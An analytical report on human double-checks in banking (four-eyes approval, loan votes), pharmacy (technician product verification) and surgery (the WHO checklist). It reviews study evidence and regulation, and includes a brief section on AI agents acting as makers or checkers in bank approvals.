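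Approval did not make the ratings better at predicting defaults. At the two banks with default records, firms that loan officers had upgraded were less likely to default, so the upgrades contained real information. The credit officers' corrections had no significant relation to default. However, the data included only 161 defaults, which may be too few to detect a modest benefit.

The evidence of inflation comes mostly from comparing banks that almost always required approval with banks that almost never did, and these may differ in other ways. Only one bank had many ratings both with and without required approval. When Brown and colleagues accounted for loan officers' experience, the estimated inflation at that bank fell to 0.09 of a notch and was no longer statistically significant.

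The two studies are compatible. Berg measured how many approved mortgages failed, while Brown and colleagues measured how accurate the ratings were, and a check can keep out bad loans without making ratings more accurate. Mortgage decisions also depend mostly on figures such as income and house prices, which a risk manager in another city can verify. Assessing a small firm depends more on what the loan officer has learned from meeting the owner, which the credit officer has to take on trust.

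In both studies, the second approver's interests conflict with the first person's. A second approval may not help when both people stand to gain from the same wrongdoing. In a 2011 laboratory bribery experiment, the economist Christina Schickora found that corruption increased when officials had to decide in pairs. A laboratory game leaves out much of what would deter a banker, such as prison, but the finding is still a reason to pay the maker and the checker differently, as Berg's bank did, rather than only adding a signature.

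### Where banks do without the second person

Four-eyes control has never covered everything. If a company doesn't have enough staff to check every payment, Kayhan advises checking only certain types or values. A threshold saves most of the labour because there are many small payments, but a thief can stay below it. If every payment above £10,000 needs a checker, a dishonest clerk can steal £54,000 in six payments of £9,000. To prevent this, the company also has to limit the total that one person can send in a day.

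German banks may approve a loan with one vote if they class it as low-risk. Each bank sets its own threshold, and BaFin says standardised retail lending would usually fall below it. At Berg's bank, 89% of mortgage applications needed no risk manager. Very small banks can do without the two departmental votes if their directors process and decide the risky loans themselves. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that banks could previously waive the separation of departments only if they had lent no more than €100 million, had just two senior managers and ran a simple lending business. The draft 2026 rules made such exemptions easier to use.

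Practice varied even more among Swiss banks. Of those Brown and colleagues studied, three required approval for at least 90% of ratings, one required it for 2%, and one never required it. The banks used the same rating model and did not compete with one another for small-business clients, so differences in competitive pressure for those clients are unlikely to explain why the banks' use of the check differed so much.

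In payments, the largest reduction in human checks comes from straight-through processing, in which a payment goes from instruction to settlement without anyone handling it. Software checks each payment against set rules, and people see only the exceptions. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, point out that automated controls can cover every transaction in detail, which people could not. But people may never see an error that the software does not flag.

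Citigroup responded to the $81 trillion error by promising to replace manual entry with automation. That removes typing errors, but it would not have prevented the Revlon payment, where people misunderstood how the software worked.

Automated loan decisions also depend on the data someone enters. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied loans that a bank decided on hard data alone. They found that a loan was more likely to default if the loan officer had made extra attempts at scoring it, which suggests that officers were changing the inputs until the loan was approved. They also report that officers with poor sales manipulated the inputs more toward the end of the year, and that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. A bank that replaces the risk manager with a score therefore still needs someone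 to check the data used to calculate it.

### Why the rest has lasted

A bank that drops the check on its own payments saves on wages but bears the losses itself, whereas in a hospital the patient suffers first from a missed error. Citibank had about $500 million at stake in the Revlon case, which would cover the wages of a great many checkers. This self-interest probably explains why banks keep dual approval for large payments and give it up for small ones. It also explains why Citi can offer the control to business customers at no extra charge, since the customers supply the checkers.

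Self-interest does less to preserve four-eyes control in lending, because loan officers earn their bonuses long before borrowers default. Regulation therefore matters more. BaFin requires all German banks to get two votes on risky loans, but each bank decides which loans count as risky, and a bank under pressure can narrow its definition without breaking any rule. The bank Berg studied instead widened its definition during the financial crisis and sent more loans to its risk managers.

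Regulators also punish weak controls. American regulators fined Citigroup $400 million in 2020. Shibu links the fine to the Revlon payment, but The Business Times' *Citi underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion after incorrectly recording trades* attributes it to longstanding problems with risk management and data. In 2024, a few months after the $81 trillion credit, the regulators fined the bank another $136 million for fixing its data problems too slowly. Such fines give banks good reason to keep their controls, but an automated control that works can satisfy a regulator as well as a second employee can.

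### AI agents as makers and checkers

An AI agent could take over the job of either maker or checker. As a maker, it would prepare payments or loan applications for a person to approve. This would keep the human checkpoint, but the checker would have more to review because an agent can prepare requests much faster than a clerk. As a checker, the agent would review work prepared by a person or another agent, and the human checkpoint would disappear if no person had to release the transaction.

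The German rules already cover automated lending. BaFin requires a bank to specify the products, customer segments and limits for which it allows automated decisions, and to manage the risks of the models it uses. This leaves considerable room to automate low-risk loans that need only one vote. For riskier loans, BaFin's guidance refers to the "employee" responsible for the back office's vote, who must have access to all the important documents. A bank would have trouble reconciling that wording with giving the vote to an AI agent, although BaFin could later change the wording.

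Separation of duties would be hard to preserve if agents did both jobs. BaFin requires banks that process loans by computer to maintain the separation through suitable procedures and safeguards. If one employee could rewrite both agents' instructions, that employee would have the kind of control Leeson had in Singapore, even if the agents had different names and passwords. Two agents built on the same model might also misread a payment screen in the same way, as the three people at Citibank did. In a safer design, the checking agent would work from different records, such as account balances, and a person outside the sales department would release large payments and risky loans.

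## The pharmacist's final check

A bank can usually decide which payments need a second person's approval, but an American pharmacy has much less choice. Traditionally, a pharmacist has had to check every prescription before the patient receives it, however routine the drug. US pharmacies filled 6.7 billion prescriptions in 2022, according to *Danger Behind the Counter?*, a training course on workload (Gianutsos, 2025).

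The pharmacist's work includes two checks. In the clinical review, the pharmacist judges whether the drug is right for the patient. In the product check, someone makes sure the right drug is in the bottle. Pharmacists have mostly kept the clinical review, but a growing number of places let them hand the product check to technicians, the assistants who enter prescriptions, count tablets and label bottles. Under technician product verification, also called tech-check-tech, one trained technician checks the product another has prepared.

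### One prescription, two checks

Suppose a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient who already takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. Together the two drugs can cause serious muscle damage. The prescription arrives in the pharmacy's electronic queue, and a technician enters it into the patient's record. According to *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety*, the technician sometimes has to type in the drug, strength and directions by hand.

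A pharmacist compares the entry with the doctor's order and considers the dose and the patient's allergies and other medicines. The software may flag the simvastatin, but the pharmacist has to decide whether the warning matters. In this case it does, so the pharmacist phones the doctor, who chooses another antibiotic.

A technician then takes the new drug from the shelf, counts out the tablets and labels the bottle. Pharmacists in the focus groups for *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* said that the person doing the product check opens the bottle, rereads the label, matches the National Drug Code (a number that identifies the drug, its maker and its package) and compares the tablets with a reference picture. Barcode scanners help, but interruptions, heavy workloads and pills of similar size make mistakes more likely.

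Neither check can replace the other. If the pharmacist had missed the interaction, even a perfect product check would not have caught it, because that check only confirms that the bottle holds the drug the doctor ordered.

### Who must do the checking

Each state has a pharmacy practice act that reserves certain tasks for pharmacists, and a board of pharmacy that licenses them and enforces the rules. *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice* (Andreski, Martin and colleagues, 2020) noted that most states reserved the product check for pharmacists.

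The federal Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 requires states to provide for a clinical review of the patient's drug therapy before a pharmacy fills a prescription under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The review must cover interactions, duplicate drugs, wrong doses and allergies, among other problems, and the pharmacist must offer to counsel the patient. Some states go further, such as Wisconsin, where a pharmacist must assess every prescription and consult with the patient, whoever is paying.

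The product check therefore has weaker legal protection than the clinical review. A state can reassign the product check by changing its own rules, and Wisconsin's board can waive those rules for a pilot. But a state that abolished the clinical review for Medicaid patients would conflict with federal law.

Pharmacists also have a personal reason to be careful, because a board can suspend or revoke their licences after an error. Gianutsos describes a case in Nevada in which two pharmacists mistakenly gave a pregnant woman misoprostol, a drug that can end a pregnancy, instead of her fertility treatment. The board fined both pharmacists and suspended their licences. It also fined the chain that employed them $10,000, and the chain's lawyer objected that the company had done nothing wrong.

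Most board investigations focus on the pharmacist rather than on conditions in the pharmacy. The heaviest penalty can therefore fall on someone with little control over staffing, while the company that sets staffing levels may pay a fine that would barely affect it.

### Pressure at the counter

American pharmacies dispensed over 50% more prescriptions in 2022 than in 2009, and their staff now also give vaccines and run tests. According to Gianutsos, chains have cut staff and closed stores while giving the remaining employees more duties. Many chains also measure how fast employees fill prescriptions and answer the phone. One chain pharmacist told a reporter that her employer had reprimanded her for verifying prescriptions too slowly, although her extra care had caught several serious mistakes.

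In a national survey released in 2022, nearly 75% of pharmacists felt they did not have enough time to do their clinical work safely. A California survey found that 91% of chain pharmacists said they lacked the staff for adequate patient care. Unhappy pharmacists may be more likely to answer such surveys, but several studies also found that errors increased once a pharmacist filled more than about 20 to 24 prescriptions an hour. At 24 an hour, the pharmacist has two and a half minutes for each prescription, including both checks, phone calls and any conversation with the patient.

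The clinical review can fail even while it is still required. When the *Chicago Tribune* sent investigators to local pharmacies with pairs of prescriptions that could interact dangerously, 52% of the pharmacies failed to warn them, though the rule applied to all of them.

Some states have responded by regulating working conditions. California bans quotas for pharmacists at chains and lets the pharmacist in charge call in more staff, although inspectors have had trouble enforcing the rules. Nevada's board proposed minimum staffing levels for certain chain pharmacies. The National Association of Chain Drug Stores (NACDS) commissioned an analysis from a firm that was also the governor's pollster. The firm estimated that the proposal would add $39.3 million to pharmacies' wage costs and require more pharmacists than the state could supply. NACDS (2026) reports that the governor reviewed the analysis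 and directed the board to withdraw the proposal permanently.

The chains would rather relieve pharmacists by giving technicians more work. The National Association of Chain Drug Stores (NACDS) funded its 2018 position paper, *Pharmacy Technician Role Expansion*, and academics at the University of Pittsburgh edited it. The paper estimates that community pharmacists spend only 21% of their time on patient care unrelated to dispensing. It cites a hospital study in which a pharmacist's visual check took about six seconds per prescription. Even at that speed, the hospital could have freed more than 1,200 pharmacist hours a year by having technicians check products with a barcode scanner.

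In six seconds, a pharmacist can compare a tablet with a picture but has little time to notice anything unexpected. The speed of the product check helps explain why it was the first part of the pharmacist's work to be delegated. The task is also repetitive, the right answer is usually clear, and an auditor can repeat the check to see whether it was correct.

### Trials of technician checking

Technicians were checking one another's work in some American hospitals by 1978. The best-known early trial took place at two Los Angeles hospitals, which asked the California board to waive its rules. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) examines the checking of cassettes, which hold a patient's medicines in individually packaged doses.

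Researchers first measured how accurately 29 pharmacists checked cassettes, then trained 41 technicians, including three pharmacy interns, to do the same. The technicians had to reach at least 99.8% accuracy in a test before checking cassettes as a daily job. Two left the programme before completing the test, and the other 39 passed. The technicians averaged 99.89% accuracy, or about 11 errors per 10,000 doses, while the pharmacists averaged 99.52%, or about 48 errors. The pharmacists' average was below the technicians' pass mark.

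The technicians had just been trained for this one task and had to qualify for it, while the pharmacists' figure is a baseline from before the programme, so the comparison doesn't show that technicians are naturally better checkers. It does suggest that years of pharmacy education are not what makes someone good at checking a cassette.

Community pharmacies, where customers wait in the shop, are a less controlled setting than hospital pharmacies. In 2014, seven community pharmacies in Iowa began letting technicians check refills, which are repeat supplies of a medicine the patient already takes. The Iowa Pharmacy Association's *A Pharmacy Pilot or Demonstration Research Project for a New Practice Model* (2016) reports 15 errors in 5,565 pharmacist-checked refills, or 0.27%. Over the next 18 months, auditors found 33 errors in 5,950 technician-checked refills, or 0.56%.

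The difference was not statistically significant, and 19 of the 33 errors involved the safety cap, not the medicine. Only four counted as patient-safety errors, compared with two at baseline. But the trial covered only seven pharmacies, and most of the errors occurred at one of them, so it could easily have missed a real increase. The association calls that pharmacy an outlier that struggled to adopt the new system. Without that pharmacy, the technicians' error rate would have been 0.22%, slightly lower than the pharmacists'. Yet this pharmacy may be the most informative of the seven, because a change in the law would reach many pharmacies that find the new system difficult.

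Andreski and colleagues then ran a larger pilot in Wisconsin. To become a checker, a technician had to verify 1,000 prescriptions with at least 99.8% accuracy while a pharmacist rechecked every one. Each pharmacy first measured its pharmacists' accuracy by having a second person recheck at least 50 prescriptions a day for 15 days. Once technicians took over, a pharmacist audited at least 5% of each technician's work every day.

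Audits found errors in about 21 of the 12,891 prescriptions that pharmacists verified (0.16%) and about three of the 27,447 that technicians verified (0.01%). When Andreski and colleagues gave each pharmacy equal weight, the average error rate fell from 0.19% with pharmacist verification to 0.03% with technician verification, a statistically significant difference.

Earlier studies, mostly in hospitals, had similar results. A literature review that NACDS cites found average accuracy of 99.6% for technicians and 99.3% for pharmacists. Gianutsos considers technician checking well validated in hospitals and similar institutions.

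### From pilot pharmacies to ordinary ones

The Wisconsin pharmacies were far from typical. Andreski and colleagues chose them for their exemplary record in patient care, and many belonged to a network of accredited pharmacies. Of the 16 that joined, one left because of staff turnover and two because new software did not fit their workflow. An overstretched chain store might face both problems, so the pilot is weakest as evidence about the stores where mistakes are most likely.

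Technicians also had an easier set of prescriptions. They could not verify medicines that the pharmacy had to mix, prescriptions for mailing or delivery, or any prescription that needed a software override. If the pharmacists' baseline included some of these, the comparison favours the technicians. The pharmacies reported their own errors, and NACDS helped fund the study.

Gianutsos gives 1% to 2% as a commonly accepted estimate of the dispensing error rate, at least six times the rate for Wisconsin's pharmacists before the pilot. Part of the gap exists because the estimate uses a broader definition of error, which can include a missed drug interaction. But the pilot pharmacies may also have been more careful than pharmacies usually are, or their auditors may have missed errors.

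Judging a checker by the errors that remain is also difficult because their number depends on how accurately technicians filled the prescriptions. If technicians fill one prescription in 100 wrongly and the checker misses one error in ten, 0.1% of prescriptions go out wrong. The same share goes out wrong if technicians fill one in 50 wrongly and the checker misses one error in 20. More careful filling could therefore have lowered Wisconsin's error rate even if the checking had not improved. Planting errors avoids this problem. Andreski and colleagues cite a 1991 study that planted errors at three Minnesota hospitals and found trained technicians at least 99.94% accurate.

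None of these trials had a group with no second check, so they can show who is able to do the check but not how much it reduces harm. Their results support only the conclusion that trained technicians in well-run pharmacies can check products about as accurately as pharmacists, provided someone audits their work. Technicians elsewhere may have had much less preparation. Burke (2020), in *Embracing the Evolution of Pharmacy Practice by Empowering Pharmacy Technicians*, wants technicians to do more but points out that education and certification requirements vary widely between states.

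### How far the law has moved

The number of states that allow technician checking depends on the definition, since a state might allow it only in hospitals, only for some drugs, or only with a scanner. In its *Survey of Pharmacy Law* (2026), the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) asks each state whether technicians in community pharmacies may check one another's work. Gianutsos writes that few states have adopted technician checking for community pharmacies, though his source dates from 2017 and several states have changed their rules since.

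Wisconsin made its pilot rules permanent. Iowa, whose pilot covered only refills, now has a general rule on technician verification with the help of technology. The rule (Iowa Legislature, 2025) requires an audit of at least 1% of each technician's verified prescriptions or 25 prescriptions, whichever is greater. This is much lighter than Wisconsin's 5%. If a technician let one error through in every 100 prescriptions, an audit of 25 would find no errors about 78% of the time.

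North Carolina has moved more slowly. In 2011 it began letting specially qualified technicians validate some of their colleagues' work in hospitals. According to the North Carolina Board of Pharmacy's *July 2026 North Carolina State Newsletter* (2026), the state extended this permission in May 2026 to other health care facilities, such as nursing homes and prisons, but not to ordinary community pharmacies.

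Colorado passed a broader law the same month. *House Bill 26-1336* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) lets a pharmacist who has completed the clinical review delegate the product check to a technician. Technicians may not check controlled drugs, such as opioids, or do any task that requires clinical judgement. The pharmacy must record errors, including those it catches before they reach a patient, and plan how to maintain pharmacists' hours and use that time for patient care. The state board has until the end of 2026 to write detailed rules, including rules on liability.

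Pharmacies do not always use technician checking where it is allowed. *Design and Implementation of Tech-Check-Tech Programs in North Dakota Pharmacies* (2022) describes it as underused. Training takes time, and someone else has to fill prescriptions while a technician checks them. Six of Iowa's seven pilot pharmacies added staff, often one part-time worker for 10 to 20 hours a week.

Britain is loosening supervision by pharmacists in two stages. The first, in force since 7 January 2026, lets an absent pharmacist authorise staff to hand out prescriptions that are already checked and bagged. Pharmaceutical Society NI, the regulator in Northern Ireland, notes that this brings the law into line with home delivery and automated collection, where patients already received medicines without a pharmacist present.

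The second stage, due to start on 10 December 2026, goes further. It will allow a pharmacist to authorise a technician to prepare and dispense medicines, or to supervise others who do so (Colquhoun, 2025, *Relaxed pharmacy supervision from 7 January*). Until then, a pharmacist must do or supervise this work. The second stage will not apply in Northern Ireland until technicians there become a regulated profession.

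The pharmacy chains welcomed the reform. In CCA's *Comment* (2026), the head of their trade association called it the basis for the greatest evolution in pharmacy practice for 90 years. Community Pharmacy England, which represents pharmacy owners, broadly supported the proposals and described them as reducing pharmacists' direct involvement in supervising dispensing.

### Scanners and automated dispensing

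Machines can also do part of the product check. In the hospital study of 2,015 doses that NACDS cites, technicians with barcode scanners had no errors, while pharmacists checking by eye had an error rate of 0.7%. Scanning avoids mistakes caused by fatigue or similar drug names. But scanning the barcode on a stock bottle cannot show whether someone later put the wrong number of tablets in the patient's bottle or mixed in tablets from another bottle.

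States have so far combined these machines with human checks. The Arizona Administrative Code lets technicians verify products using technology but prohibits them from doing the final accuracy check of the label. In North Carolina, a qualified technician may confirm that an automated system has selected the correct dose if a pharmacist has already reviewed the patient's drugs. Colorado's list of tasks that can be delegated includes the use of "barcode or other technology" to verify a drug before a health-care provider gives it to a patient. That wording may cover AI image recognition, but the act treats the technology as a tool for people working under a pharmacist's supervision.

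Automation could also replace part of the clinical review. In 2026 North Carolina's board proposed a rule on standardised orders for hospitals and similar facilities. A pharmacist manager would set criteria for giving certain medicines, which would be considered safe for every patient who met the criteria, whatever else that patient took. The pharmacy could then dispense these medicines without reviewing each patient's drugs, so a pharmacist would exercise judgement once for a whole group of patients. This may be sensible for a low-risk medicine, but it resembles a bank's threshold for small payments, and the board could come under pressure to widen the criteria later.

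### Patients' safety or pharmacists' status?

The pharmacist's final check may be required because it protects patients, or because the licence protects pharmacists' jobs and standing while technicians take over the routine work. The evidence supports both explanations, to degrees that vary from check to check.

Patients probably benefit when someone checks the product for a wrong drug or strength, but the trials give little reason to think this person must be a pharmacist. If safety alone had determined the law, hospitals' good results might have changed it sooner. But regulators had reason to wait for evidence from community pharmacies, where the first statewide pilot began only in 2014.

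Pharmacists' own associations helped run the pilots in Iowa and Wisconsin, so simple protectionism does not explain the history well. The associations were trying to hand off routine work to make time for vaccinations, medication reviews and counselling. This could help patients and also strengthen the profession's claim to be paid for clinical care.

In Iowa's pilot, the share of pharmacists' time spent on patient care rose from 15.9% to 35.1%, and the services they provided rose from 2.88 to 5.15 an hour. But most of these services earned the pharmacy nothing. Paid services rose only from 0.11 to 0.35 an hour, which was not a statistically significant increase. A chain that frees up a pharmacist's time therefore has a financial reason to cut the pharmacist's hours or fill more prescriptions rather than leave that time for patient care. Colorado's act reduces this incentive by also requiring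 many health plans to cover services that pharmacists are qualified to provide.

The pilots are weaker evidence of how pharmacists elsewhere would spend their time. Pharmacies in Wisconsin's pilot had to declare that they did not intend to use it to reduce staffing. Only one of them kept good enough records to show how its pharmacists spent their time, so its results may not be typical. Those pharmacists cut dispensing from 61.7% of their time to 13.7% and more than doubled the share they spent on patient care.

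The case for requiring a pharmacist is stronger for the clinical review, because recognising a dangerous combination and deciding what to do about it requires knowledge of drugs. But pharmacists still did this review in the pilots, so the results don't show how well anyone else would do it. The Chicago test suggests that a licence is not enough when the pharmacist is rushed. The effect of technician checking on patient safety will depend largely on whether pharmacies let pharmacists spend the time it saves on the clinical review.

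## The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its 19-item surgical safety checklist in 2008. The operating team confirms the items aloud at three points in an operation. The checklist is a looser human checkpoint than the pharmacist's final check, because the whole team does the checking and the list doesn't require the surgeon to get any particular person's approval. It also costs less, since everyone involved is already in the room.

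### The three pauses

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) sets out who speaks at each pause. At sign-in, before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the operation, its site on the body and their consent. They also check for allergies, airway problems and the risk of heavy bleeding, and check that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.

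The whole team takes part in the time-out, just before the first cut. Team members introduce themselves by name and role and confirm the patient, the site and the procedure. The surgeon describes any critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. Anaesthesia staff raise any concerns about the patient, and nurses report on sterility and equipment. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

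A nurse leads the sign-out before the patient leaves the room. The nurse reads out the name of the procedure, the counts of needles, sponges and instruments, and the label on any specimen. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthesia professional then discuss the patient's recovery.

A wrong answer at any pause should delay the operation. If the consent form names the left knee and the scan shows damage to the right, the surgeon should not cut until the team has settled which is correct. If the count is one sponge short, the missing sponge may still be inside the patient, and somebody has to find it.

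The time-out also has to come early enough. In a case from *CORESS feedback*, a surgeon injected local anaesthetic into the wrong side of a patient. The ink mark was out of sight, and the patient, who had been sedated before the time-out, was awake but did not object. The surgeon now holds the time-out before sedation, but mainly credited an earlier team briefing and colleagues who felt able to speak up with preventing anything worse.

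### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Between October 2007 and September 2008 they followed 3,733 patients having operations other than heart surgery, introduced the checklist, and then followed 3,955 more. The rate of death in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

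Neither a single hospital nor the presence of observers in some operating rooms explained the result. But the study had no comparison group, so anything else that improved over the same months would have made the checklist look more effective. Each hospital also had a local project leader, support from management and a visit from the researchers, who had told it where its care fell short.

The researchers tracked six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. More than four in ten patients still missed at least one step, so it is surprising that deaths fell by nearly half. Better teamwork may explain some of the drop in deaths, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held the introductions and briefings.

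### Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, which provided a much larger test. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted one, covering 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after.

After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days or during the hospital stay went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, and no single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more.

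In the Ontario study, the odds ratio for death after hospitals adopted the checklist was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. This is strong evidence against a dramatic effect, such as a halving of deaths, but only weak evidence against a modest one, because the interval allows for a fall of up to a fifth. If the small drop was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in the three months after adoption.

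### Two randomised trials

When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist works. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues later reported one from Norway, which used a stepped-wedge design, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* explains that surgical units in two hospitals switched to the checklist one after another, in random order, until all of them used it. For most of the trial, some units used the checklist and others did not, so a general improvement in care was less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the checklist.

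*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, gives the trial's sample as 4,475. Total complications fell significantly, including infections, bleeding and unplanned returns to the operating theatre, but deaths did not. The review also notes serious weaknesses. The researchers left out the 25.6% of procedures in which teams should have complied with the checklist but did not. If teams skipped it when a patient was in trouble, excluding these cases would make the checklist look better than it was. But patients in the checklist group were more likely to be having emergency surgery, which would make it look worse.

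A smaller trial in India randomised 700 individual patients. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications were less common in the checklist group, but the total complication rate was not lower. The surgical teams knew which patients were in that group and might have carried checklist habits over to the others, which would hide some of the benefit.

### Why the results differ

Some of the hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied had a lot of room to improve. None of the eight held formal team briefings before surgery, and only two routinely confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud. With the checklist, the death rate at the four hospitals in richer countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. At the other four it fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

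Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since 61% went home on the day of the operation, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study. But this cannot fully explain the different results, because the death rate among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital did not fall significantly either. It was 1.71% before the checklist was introduced, at least as high as the rate that the eight hospitals nearly halved, and 1.58% afterwards.

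Training probably matters more. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. According to Urbach and colleagues, the other studies that found effects as large as those at the eight hospitals either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists.

It is less clear how much harm imposing the checklist did. More than a third of the Ontario hospitals started using it in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began. That timing looks more like compliance than enthusiasm, but hospitals that adopted the checklist earlier did no better.

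Published studies also tend to overstate the checklist's benefit, because people often work more carefully when they know that researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect) and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it. The Ontario study is less open to selective reporting because it covered nearly every hospital in the province.

Poor use of the checklist could also explain the weak results in Ontario. At one Dutch hospital, teams fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before, the odds ratio for death was 0.23 for patients whose teams completed the whole list, 1.16 for those whose teams completed part of it and 1.57 for those whose teams completed none. A checklist cannot plausibly cut the odds of death by three quarters. A team whose patient is bleeding heavily has less time for a list, so many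 of the patients without a complete checklist were probably already sicker.

### What the records show and what cameras show

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Harvard patient-safety expert Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial published with the Ontario study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The person who reports compliance is usually a member of the team and may be under pressure to say that all went well.

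In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with what a nurse had ticked in the electronic record. When reviewing the recordings, they counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items.

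| Pause | Items done, on video | Items done, in the record | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 40% | 80% | 1.8 minutes |
| Time-out | 47% | 95% | 0.7 minutes |
| Sign-out | 57% | 92% | 0.7 minutes |
| All three | 47% | 89% | |

The teams held a sign-in and a time-out every time, but the typical time-out took about 42 seconds for eight items. They skipped the sign-out in nine operations, though the records showed a sign-out in 93% of cases, so at least six of the recorded sign-outs did not happen. On average, 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing for the checklist.

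The video count may be too strict, because a nurse can check an item without mentioning it. The study also covered only one operating room. But everyone there had agreed to the recording, so ordinary practice could be worse.

Other studies have found similar gaps. Colorado hospitals described the checklist as standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, sent trained observers to 854 operations at ten hospitals and judged compliance suboptimal. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, studied 212 blood-vessel procedures at a Belgian centre. According to *Mining the Gap*, a commentary by Turley and Brindle (2026), the study also found a gap between reported and observed use. Teams with more experienced surgeons were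 less likely to complete the checklist.

Some hospitals do well. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports that teams at a Swiss academic hospital confirmed most items in 97% to 100% of 72 directly observed time-outs. Being watched may have made the teams more careful, but the result suggests that a surgical team can complete the whole list when it wants to.

Surgical teams may read a checklist item aloud without paying it much attention. The trade publication OR Manager describes an analysis of 591 operations in which teams covered about 96% of the items before the first cut but scored only 77% to 81% for fidelity, meaning how purposefully they completed them.

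### Who required the checklist

Governments adopted the checklist quickly. The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up nationwide programmes by January 2009, when Haynes and colleagues published their results, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Urbach and colleagues say the British National Health Service's programme began a few weeks after publication. On either account, the service acted on the evidence of at most one before-and-after study.

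Ontario still requires its hospitals to report their use of the checklist. The Ottawa Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist* page lists 29,794 operations at three campuses between April and December 2025, with the checklist completed for all but 18.

In the United States, pressure comes partly from accreditation. *The surgical time-out* reports that the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, included a pause before surgery in its safety goals for 2024. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, also used to have a measure for hospital outpatient departments, OP-25, that recorded whether a hospital used a safe surgery checklist covering three periods of an operation (Mathias, 2017, *CMS finalizes outpatient PPS, ASC payment system, quality reporting changes for 2018*).

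Medicare decided in November 2017 to drop that measure. Slides from the Quality Reporting Center (2017), which explains Medicare's reporting rules to hospitals, give two reasons. Performance was "so high and unvarying that meaningful improvements cannot be made", and the burden of reporting it outweighed its value. Medicare also dropped the equivalent measure for outpatient surgery centres. CMS (2017), the agency that runs Medicare, listed the cuts for surgery centres among its efforts to reduce paperwork.

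The decision was reasonable on its own terms, because a question that nearly every hospital answers with yes does little to distinguish between them. But OP-25 measured whether a hospital used a checklist, not how well its teams completed it. The Copenhagen hospital could have answered yes even though its teams spoke fewer than half the items aloud. Medicare's decision removed one reason to keep a record of the checklist, though it did not tell hospitals to stop using it. In a question-and-answer document from the Quality Reporting Center, one participant asked whether the checklist still had to be in medical records now that nobody was reporting it.

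*No signs of check-list fatigue* reports that most Swiss hospitals have adopted the time-out, although the law does not require it. Professional norms can therefore establish the practice without a legal duty, at least where it adds little burden.

### A rule that costs three minutes

The three pauses in Copenhagen took about three minutes in total. The median patient spent two hours and 41 minutes in the operating room, so the checklist used about 2% of that time. The hospital would have to skip roughly 50 checklists to save enough time for one more operation. Because four to six people are usually present, the pauses take up about 15 minutes of staff time per operation, but the hospital would pay these people anyway.

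A hospital that abolished the checklist would therefore gain almost nothing over its rivals. It would also have to explain the decision to accreditors, and in Ontario to the public. This is enough to explain why the rule has survived on paper, whether or not the checklist works.

Competitive pressure can still affect how a team carries out the checklist. If the full checklist takes six minutes, a busy team might save three by skipping half the items, without any change to the rule. The record will look the same. Ticking a box takes so little effort that even a hospital with no interest in the checklist could report nearly perfect compliance.

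### Is a box that is always ticked still a checkpoint?

Ottawa's figures show that staff almost always record a completed checklist, but they don't measure how often a pause led someone to fetch missing equipment, give a forgotten antibiotic or stop the surgeon from operating on the wrong side. A ticked box can be like a silent approval in software, where a reviewer accepts a change without commenting and the record doesn't show whether they looked at it.

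*Surgical safety checklist* (Tartaglia and Matos, 2022) describes better evidence from a 2021 study, in which researchers introduced errors, including a wrong name, procedure and side, into the time-outs of 120 planned operations on children. Teams caught 54% of the errors. Of those caught, anaesthetists pointed out 64%, nurses 28%, trainee doctors 6% and medical students 1%.

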